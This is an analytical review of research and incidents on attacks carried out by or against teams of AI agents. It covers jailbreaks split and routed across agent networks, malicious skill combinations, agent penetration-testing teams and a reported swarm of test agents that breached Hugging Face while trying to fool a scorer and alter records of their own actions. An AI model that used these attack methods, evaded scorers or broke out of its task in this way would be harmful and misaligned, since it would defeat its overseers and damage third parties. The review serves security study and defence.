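In *Agents Under Siege*, a lone attacker splits a jailbreak into pieces and sends them through honest agents to a target that outsiders can't reach. Each link between agents can carry only a limited number of tokens at a time, and some links have a safety filter. The pieces may arrive in any order because some links are slower than others.

The attack chooses routes by solving a standard problem in network theory called minimum-cost maximum flow. If *F*(*u*, *v*) is the number of tokens that the link between agents *u* and *v* can carry, *G*(*u*, *v*) is the risk of detection per token, and *f*(*u*, *v*) is the number of tokens sent, the program minimises

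Σ *G*(*u*, *v*) *f*(*u*, *v*), with 0 ≤ *f*(*u*, *v*) ≤ *F*(*u*, *v*) on every link.

Every agent between the source and the target must pass on as many tokens as it receives, and the total must be the most the network can carry. Suppose three separate routes can each carry 100 tokens and only one has a filter. The program uses only the two unfiltered routes if the first agent can send just 200 tokens, but it has to use all three if that agent can send 300, even if the attacker's message would have fitted into 200. An attacker who mainly wanted to avoid detection would do better to fix the message length first.

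The attack optimises its text to work in whatever order the pieces arrive. *K* pieces can arrive in *K*! orders, so the program can optimise the text on a random sample of them. The sample had to be large. The ASR was 1% or less with eight orders or fewer, and 56% with 64, about half of all possible orders.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack's average success rate ranged from 41% to 81% across five small open models. Plain requests never succeeded. An ordinary optimised string, which is designed to arrive in one fixed order, succeeded 32% of the time on Mistral-7B and at most 10% on the others. The researchers describe the improvement as up to sevenfold, but the ratio means little when some of the comparison rates are zero.

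These results don't show how much the routing helped, because the attack's text also differed from that of the others. The attacker had to know the type of model at the target and part of the network's layout. Networks with more links were more vulnerable. The ASR was about 78% when every agent was linked to every other and about 60% when they formed a chain. A designer could therefore reduce the risk by removing links the agents don't need, though this may also make the agents less useful.

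Each filter also checks only part of the message, just as a monitor may check only part of a harmful task when an attacker splits it across several accounts. A filter at the target agent would have more evidence if it checked all the pieces together.

### Attacking different levels of the system

Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested attacks on a system in which a supervisor directs six specialists to answer questions about pictures. They divide the attacks into three levels. Perception attacks change the picture or the question. Communication attacks interfere with messages, shared memory or the links between agents. Reasoning attacks alter an agent's role, its tools or the steps it writes down while working out an answer.

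The researchers tested each attack separately, with five models and three reasoning methods. Inserting false steps into an agent's reasoning was the most effective, with an average attack success rate of 61.5% across the 15 combinations. Supplying fake tools, a method from earlier work, was nearly as effective at 60.5%. The most effective attack on communication, which made agents wait for one another indefinitely, averaged 52.2%.

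The main results don't include an attack on several levels at once, despite the word "hierarchical" in the title. The closest is an attack that changes both the picture and the question, which are on the same level. It did better than changing either one alone in 13 of the 15 combinations, but its average ASR was 47.6%, compared with 42.8% for the picture alone and 43.8% for the question alone. If the two single attacks were tried separately and failed independently, at least one would succeed about 68% of the time. The joint attack's small gain suggests that the two changes mostly succeed on the same questions or interfere with each other.

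Two other attacks allow a rough comparison between altering several agents and altering one. Giving several agents the same misleading instruction averaged 47.4%, and tampering with one agent's role averaged 48.9%. The instructions differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, but it gives no sign that a shared bias among several agents is more damaging.

An attacker can also make many agents give wrong answers without compromising many of them. Zhou and colleagues found that in 50–59% of failures, depending on the level, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers. A supervisor that treats agreement between its workers as evidence could easily be misled, because the workers may all have relied on the same altered picture or message.

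### Skills that do harm only in combination

Many agents can load "skills", packages of instructions, programs and reference files that other people have published. A skill isn't an agent, but several malicious skills can work together through the notes they leave in the agent's context, the text that the model reads at each step. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a skill cascading attack.

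Their example is an agent that reviews prescriptions. The first skill makes recently discontinued drugs less prominent in the patient's history. The second lowers the severity rating of interactions with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority warnings out of the summary. A developer could defend each change as a reasonable design choice, but together they can keep a doctor from seeing a serious warning.

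Under the definition, each altered skill must pass a security check by itself, the skills must together cause harm when given a realistic request, and undoing any one change must remove the harm. The third condition distinguishes the attack from one malicious skill accompanied by harmless ones.

A coordinated team of five agents built the attacks from real skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. One agent looked for tasks that use several skills, another altered the skills, and a third checked each altered skill individually. A fourth wrote test cases, and a fifth judged the results and sent failed attempts back to the appropriate agent. The researchers didn't compare the team with a single agent doing the same work.

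The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across three agent products and eight models. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.5%. The researchers ran only 213 cases, all chosen because the attack had already worked and three human reviewers had approved them. The results show that a successful attack usually works again and carries over to other models, but they don't measure how often attempts to build one succeed.

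For attacks with three altered skills, undoing one change reduced the attack success rate to 13–18%, and undoing two reduced it to single digits. The skills clearly depended on one another, but the attacks didn't always meet the definition, which requires that undoing one change remove the harm.

Checking skills one at a time helped little. Five scanners approved 87–94% of the altered skills, compared with 91–97% of the originals. An attack needs all three of its skills to pass, so if each scanner's decisions were independent, it would approve 65–84% of attacks. But it would also approve all three originals only 76–91% of the time, so rejecting every set with a flagged skill would block many harmless sets.

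Scanning all the skills together didn't solve the problem. Three scanners that did this approved 82–83% of the altered sets and 83–88% of the originals, and one approved exactly the same share of both. Four defences that monitor the agent while it works missed 83–92% of the attacks. The one that missed the fewest examined the agent's whole sequence of actions.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by prompting a language model to analyse the combination in stages. The model summarises what each skill does and when, works out what the skills would do in sequence, and then describes a situation in which the result would be unsafe. With this method, the share of attacks that passed fell by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the previous skill's output. The method helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces to the final answer, and least when an attack combined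 both approaches.

The attack only works if a user installs several of the attacker's skills. The researchers point out that one publisher could offer them as a package, which a company might approve in a single decision. They don't know how often this happens in real marketplaces. An attacker who used separate publishers would be harder to identify, but would have to persuade the same user to install every skill.

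## Teams of agents in computer intrusions

To break into a computer network, an intruder has to learn what the target runs, find a weakness, turn it into a way in, extend the access, and then find and copy whatever is worth taking. Human teams often give these jobs to different specialists. Dividing the work has a further advantage for language models, because scanning and analysis tools produce pages of output at each step and a model can keep only a limited amount of text in its context. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that long operations fill a single agent's context with irrelevant output until its reasoning gets worse. A team can give each stage to a new agent, along with a short summary of the earlier stages.

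Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues made an early case for such teams in 2024, in *Teams of LLM Agents Can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Better models may since have weakened the argument that teams help because a single agent has limited context. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026) analyses automated penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It reports that stronger models have eased the shortage of context about as much as teams did, and that single-agent designs are becoming more common.

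### A team with five roles

The CAESAR system, from *When LLMs Team Up*, divides an intrusion among five roles and works in rounds. A "detective" examines the target and records evidence. A "strategist" turns the evidence into possible routes to the goal, and a "general" picks one and assigns its steps to executors, each with tools for one kind of task. A validator then checks all the others' output and decides what the team should remember.

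To choose a route, the general estimates its chance of success *p* and its costs in tokens, time and risk of detection. It picks the route with the highest value of

*w*<sub>1</sub>*p* − *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>tokens</sub> − *w*<sub>3</sub>*c*<sub>time</sub> − *w*<sub>4</sub>*c*<sub>risk</sub>,

where the weights *w* set how much each term counts, and rejects any route that exceeds the budget for one of the costs. A promising but expensive route can therefore lose to a cheap one that is less likely to work.

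Each role writes to its own part of a temporary workspace, which the system clears after every round. Only the validator can write to the permanent memory that all the roles read. It scores each item on whether the action gives the same result when repeated, whether the item fits what the memory already holds, and whether it contributed to the outcome. Items that score below a threshold are deleted with the workspace. This should stop a wrong guess in one round from misleading the roles in the next, though scoring items on their fit with the memory also favours evidence that agrees with earlier beliefs. A mistake that gets into the memory could make similar mistakes easier to accept.

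In one example run, the team executed 934 commands and recorded 982 pieces of evidence. The validator discarded most of these, leaving 209 commands and 198 pieces of evidence in the final audit. A single agent would have had to keep the rest in its context or find its own way to discard it.

### How much of the lead comes from memory

The researchers tested CAESAR on 25 capture-the-flag exercises from a 2021 public competition, five in each of five categories. These are security puzzles in which a hidden piece of text, the flag, proves that the attacker got in. The team of agents and a single agent using the same model and tools each attempted every exercise five times. The table shows the success rates with GPT-5. The first-run figures are approximate, and the researchers give them clearly for only three categories.

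| Category | Team, all five runs | Team, first run | Single agent, all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 64% | about 40% | 28% |
| Memory corruption | 48% | about 20% | 8% |
| Reverse engineering | 36% | about 0% | 0% |
| Mixed puzzles | 48% | not stated | 12% |
| Cryptography | 28% | not stated | 0% |

The team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher than the single agent's in every category. Across all the exercises, the team succeeded in 56 of 125 runs and the single agent in 12, a gap far too large to be chance.

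But the team's memory carried over from one run to the next, so by the fifth run it could use lessons from four earlier attempts at the same exercise. The researchers describe no such memory for the single agent, so the team's first run is a fairer comparison. In the three categories with first-run figures, the team solved about 3 of 15 exercises (20%) on its first attempt, while the single agent succeeded in 9 of 75 runs (12%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all five runs, the team's success rate in those categories was 49%, so most of its lead appeared only after it had attempted the same exercises before. Even in the first run, the team may have used lessons from other exercises, since the system keeps them for later missions.

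Memory is an advantage because an intruder can often attack the same target repeatedly, but it doesn't require a team. A single agent could keep a notebook and check each entry before saving it, and a fair test of the five roles would compare them with an agent that does this. The written guidance in *RedEvoAgent* and the library of tactics in *ATTCK-R* also helped by preserving the results of earlier attempts.

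### A person between the agent and the computer

The single agent also had a slower connection to its tools. CAESAR's executors ran their own commands, while a human operator ran the single agent's commands and passed back the output. The researchers say most current models can't run terminal commands on their own in an integrated environment. But the same models ran commands through CAESAR's software, which a single agent could presumably have used too.

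The operator gave no hints, so this arrangement limited the single agent's speed more than the quality of its advice. Speed probably mattered a lot. The team executed 934 commands in the example run, and a person relaying that many in an hour would have to enter one roughly every four seconds. The reported saving of 20 to 40 minutes per exercise therefore partly reflects the time a person takes to enter commands.

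Any run longer than an hour was supposed to count as a failure, but the single agent's average time is above an hour in 48 of the 100 combinations of exercise and model, and reaches 85.9 minutes. The researchers may not have enforced the limit on the single agent, or the times may include something else. They also describe the budgets as matched but don't report how many tokens each side used, so the team may have been able to do far more reasoning.

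### Four models, but perhaps not four measurements

The researchers argue that coordination explains the team's lead over the single agent, because the team did better with all four models they tested. The team's overall success rate was 45% with GPT-5, 35% with Grok-4, 30% with Gemini 2.5 and 15% with DeepSeek-R1. The single agent's rate was about 10% with GPT-5 and Grok-4, and 1% with Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

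Some of the other results for these models are too regular to be separate measurements. The validator scored the team's reasoning on each of the 25 exercises. Compared with its score using GPT-5, the team always scored exactly 5 points lower with Gemini, 4 points lower with DeepSeek and 6 points higher with Grok. The team's times in the same table are, to within rounding, 1.10 times its GPT-5 times with Gemini, 1.22 times with DeepSeek and 0.88 times with Grok. The paper doesn't explain either pattern. The success rates don't follow such a simple rule, but the times and scores for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok shouldn't count as independent support for the conclusion.

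Some reported results are also inconsistent. The text gives the Grok-4 team success rates of 100% and 80% on two exercises, but the tables give 60% and 40%. Two tables list one of DeepSeek's 40% success rates under different exercises. These errors are too small to remove the overall gap, but they make the results for individual exercises hard to rely on.

### A team that drew more attention

None of the exercises had a defender who noticed the attack and responded. The researchers left active defenders out of scope, and they are inconsistent about what this implies. In one passage they treat capture-the-flag results as a lower bound on the benefit of coordination, but in another they warn that the results may overstate it. A long intrusion gives a team more to coordinate, but also gives a defender more chances to notice the attack.

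Their only test that recorded detection suggests that the second effect matters. In each of ten rounds of conversation, the team and a single agent separately tried to talk a simulated executive into revealing three secrets. The team obtained 14 of a possible 30 secrets and the single agent 7. However, the executive recognised the team's attempt as hostile in six rounds and the single agent's in only two. The researchers conclude that coordination lowers the risk of detection, but their table shows the opposite. Ten rounds against one simulated person are too few to settle the question.

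### When one agent does as well

Wider comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for teams. *Hackers or Hallucinators* reports that single-agent systems could outperform most multi-agent ones on capture-the-flag exercises. Brown and colleagues similarly found that their team of agents scored within the range of its strongest member working alone.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) is more favourable to teams. The researchers built agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web exercises with no public solutions, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Single agents often took steps that made sense at the time but followed no overall plan. Teams worked more systematically, especially when one agent was a planner.

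These findings may not conflict. *Hackers or Hallucinators* compares complete systems, which differ in their instructions, tools and memory as well as in the number of agents. According to the same analysis, differences in performance increasingly reflect how well a system plans, remembers and carries out commands. A single agent might get much of the benefit of a separate planner by writing a plan and returning to it.

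The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds that memory, task division and tool use can affect results as much as the choice of model. By its count, only about a quarter of studies remove parts of a system to see which ones matter.

Public exercises also make agents look more capable than they are. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a comparison with live competitions in which removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points. Memorised solutions would help a team and a single agent alike, so they distort the success rates more than the gap between them. When there are few runs, chance is a bigger problem than memorisation for measuring that gap. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding at most once in five runs, so five attempts at one exercise can't reliably separate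 a good attacker from a poor one.

### An espionage campaign with human direction

Evidence from real intrusions has to come from what investigators can establish about how the intruders got in and worked, because nobody repeats the same attack with a single agent for comparison.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used several instances of Claude Code, some of them as orchestrators, and told the model it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out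 80–90% of the operation independently.

That figure measures how much human labour the model replaced, not whether several instances achieved more than one would have with the same number of tokens. The false story about defensive testing was probably at least as important as the division of labour, because the attackers' agents might have refused the work without that story.

The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, notified the affected organisations and added classifiers to recognise similar misuse. This stopped the campaign because the attackers depended on Anthropic's service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, Anthropic could not have cut them off, and the targets would have had to detect the attack themselves.

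TrendAI investigated an operation that used 44 agents. A list of the agents' roles doesn't show whether one agent working through the same stages would have achieved less, so that question remains open here too.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much better documented, and no human directed it. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of these exercises, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 account for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

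METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* opens by counting all 1,200 as attackers, which overstates the number by about 70%. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so many of their more detailed counts are estimates.

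The agents attacked mainly because they hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

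### A team without a fixed leader

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], became an important coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Other coordinators became more active once the attack on Hugging Face began.

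The agents divided the work without being told to. Some looked for software flaws, others searched for credentials, and others concentrated on communication. They developed conventions for claiming a task, vetoing a plan or asking everyone to wait. These conventions didn't always work. In one message, an agent complained that another agent's automated output was blocking a queue the group needed, and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

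The group could learn from an experiment even if it ended one member's run, which a lone agent can't do. Some agents volunteered for tests that were likely to ruin their own chances on the exercise, so that the others could use the results. PHASEONE[big] assigned "recruiters" to find agents that had little of their budget left and persuade them to take part.

METR concludes that the group reached milestones its members probably couldn't have reached alone. Its examples are mostly attempts to fool the scorer or alter records of the agents' own actions, not parts of the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators say they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents still hadn't found a general way to deceive the scorer.

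### How the agents got in, and what they took

Individual agents made the discoveries that gave access to Hugging Face's systems. On July 10, one agent found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14 such credentials, all with permission to upload material. Early the next morning, the same agent found that a specially prepared dataset could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated files. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to use it. That afternoon, a different agent exploited a second flaw to run its own commands on the servers.

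From there the agents reached dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and collected credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the exercises. The company had earlier found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

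The agents got in through familiar kinds of weaknesses. People had exposed credentials, a service ran code contained in uploaded data, and the machines running that service held more credentials. The two software flaws were new, but skilled human intruders look for the same kinds of flaws.

Sharing discoveries also helps explain how quickly teams of agents can work. Suppose an intrusion needs two discoveries, one after the other, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making each. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes both is about 1.7%. If they share the first discovery, all 700 can look for the second, and the chance of success rises to about 94%. A single agent that kept notes and made 700 attempts at each step would have the same chance but would need far longer.

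The real agents were not independent, and nobody knows their chances of finding each flaw. Still, they went from the first exposed credentials to running commands on the servers in less than two days. In its summary, Hugging Face calls the intruder "the agent", which suggests that the work of hundreds of agents looked to the target much like that of one very persistent attacker.

### What stopped them

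A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. The investigators don't know why. The attack slowed sharply afterwards, partly because the agents had found little that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face's defences therefore don't account for all of the decline.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The agents lost access on July 13, after a weekend of moving through several internal clusters. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

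OpenAI took longer, learning of its agents' role only a week after the breach, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An alert on July 19 led the company to the evidence the next day. In the meantime, the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. One internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise what this meant. The company already had the information, but it hadn't reached the right people, so more capacity to read alerts wouldn't have fixed the problem.

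Volume was a problem for Hugging Face mainly after the attack, when it had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events and identify the decoys. Its own analysis agents did this in hours, while people would usually have needed days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.
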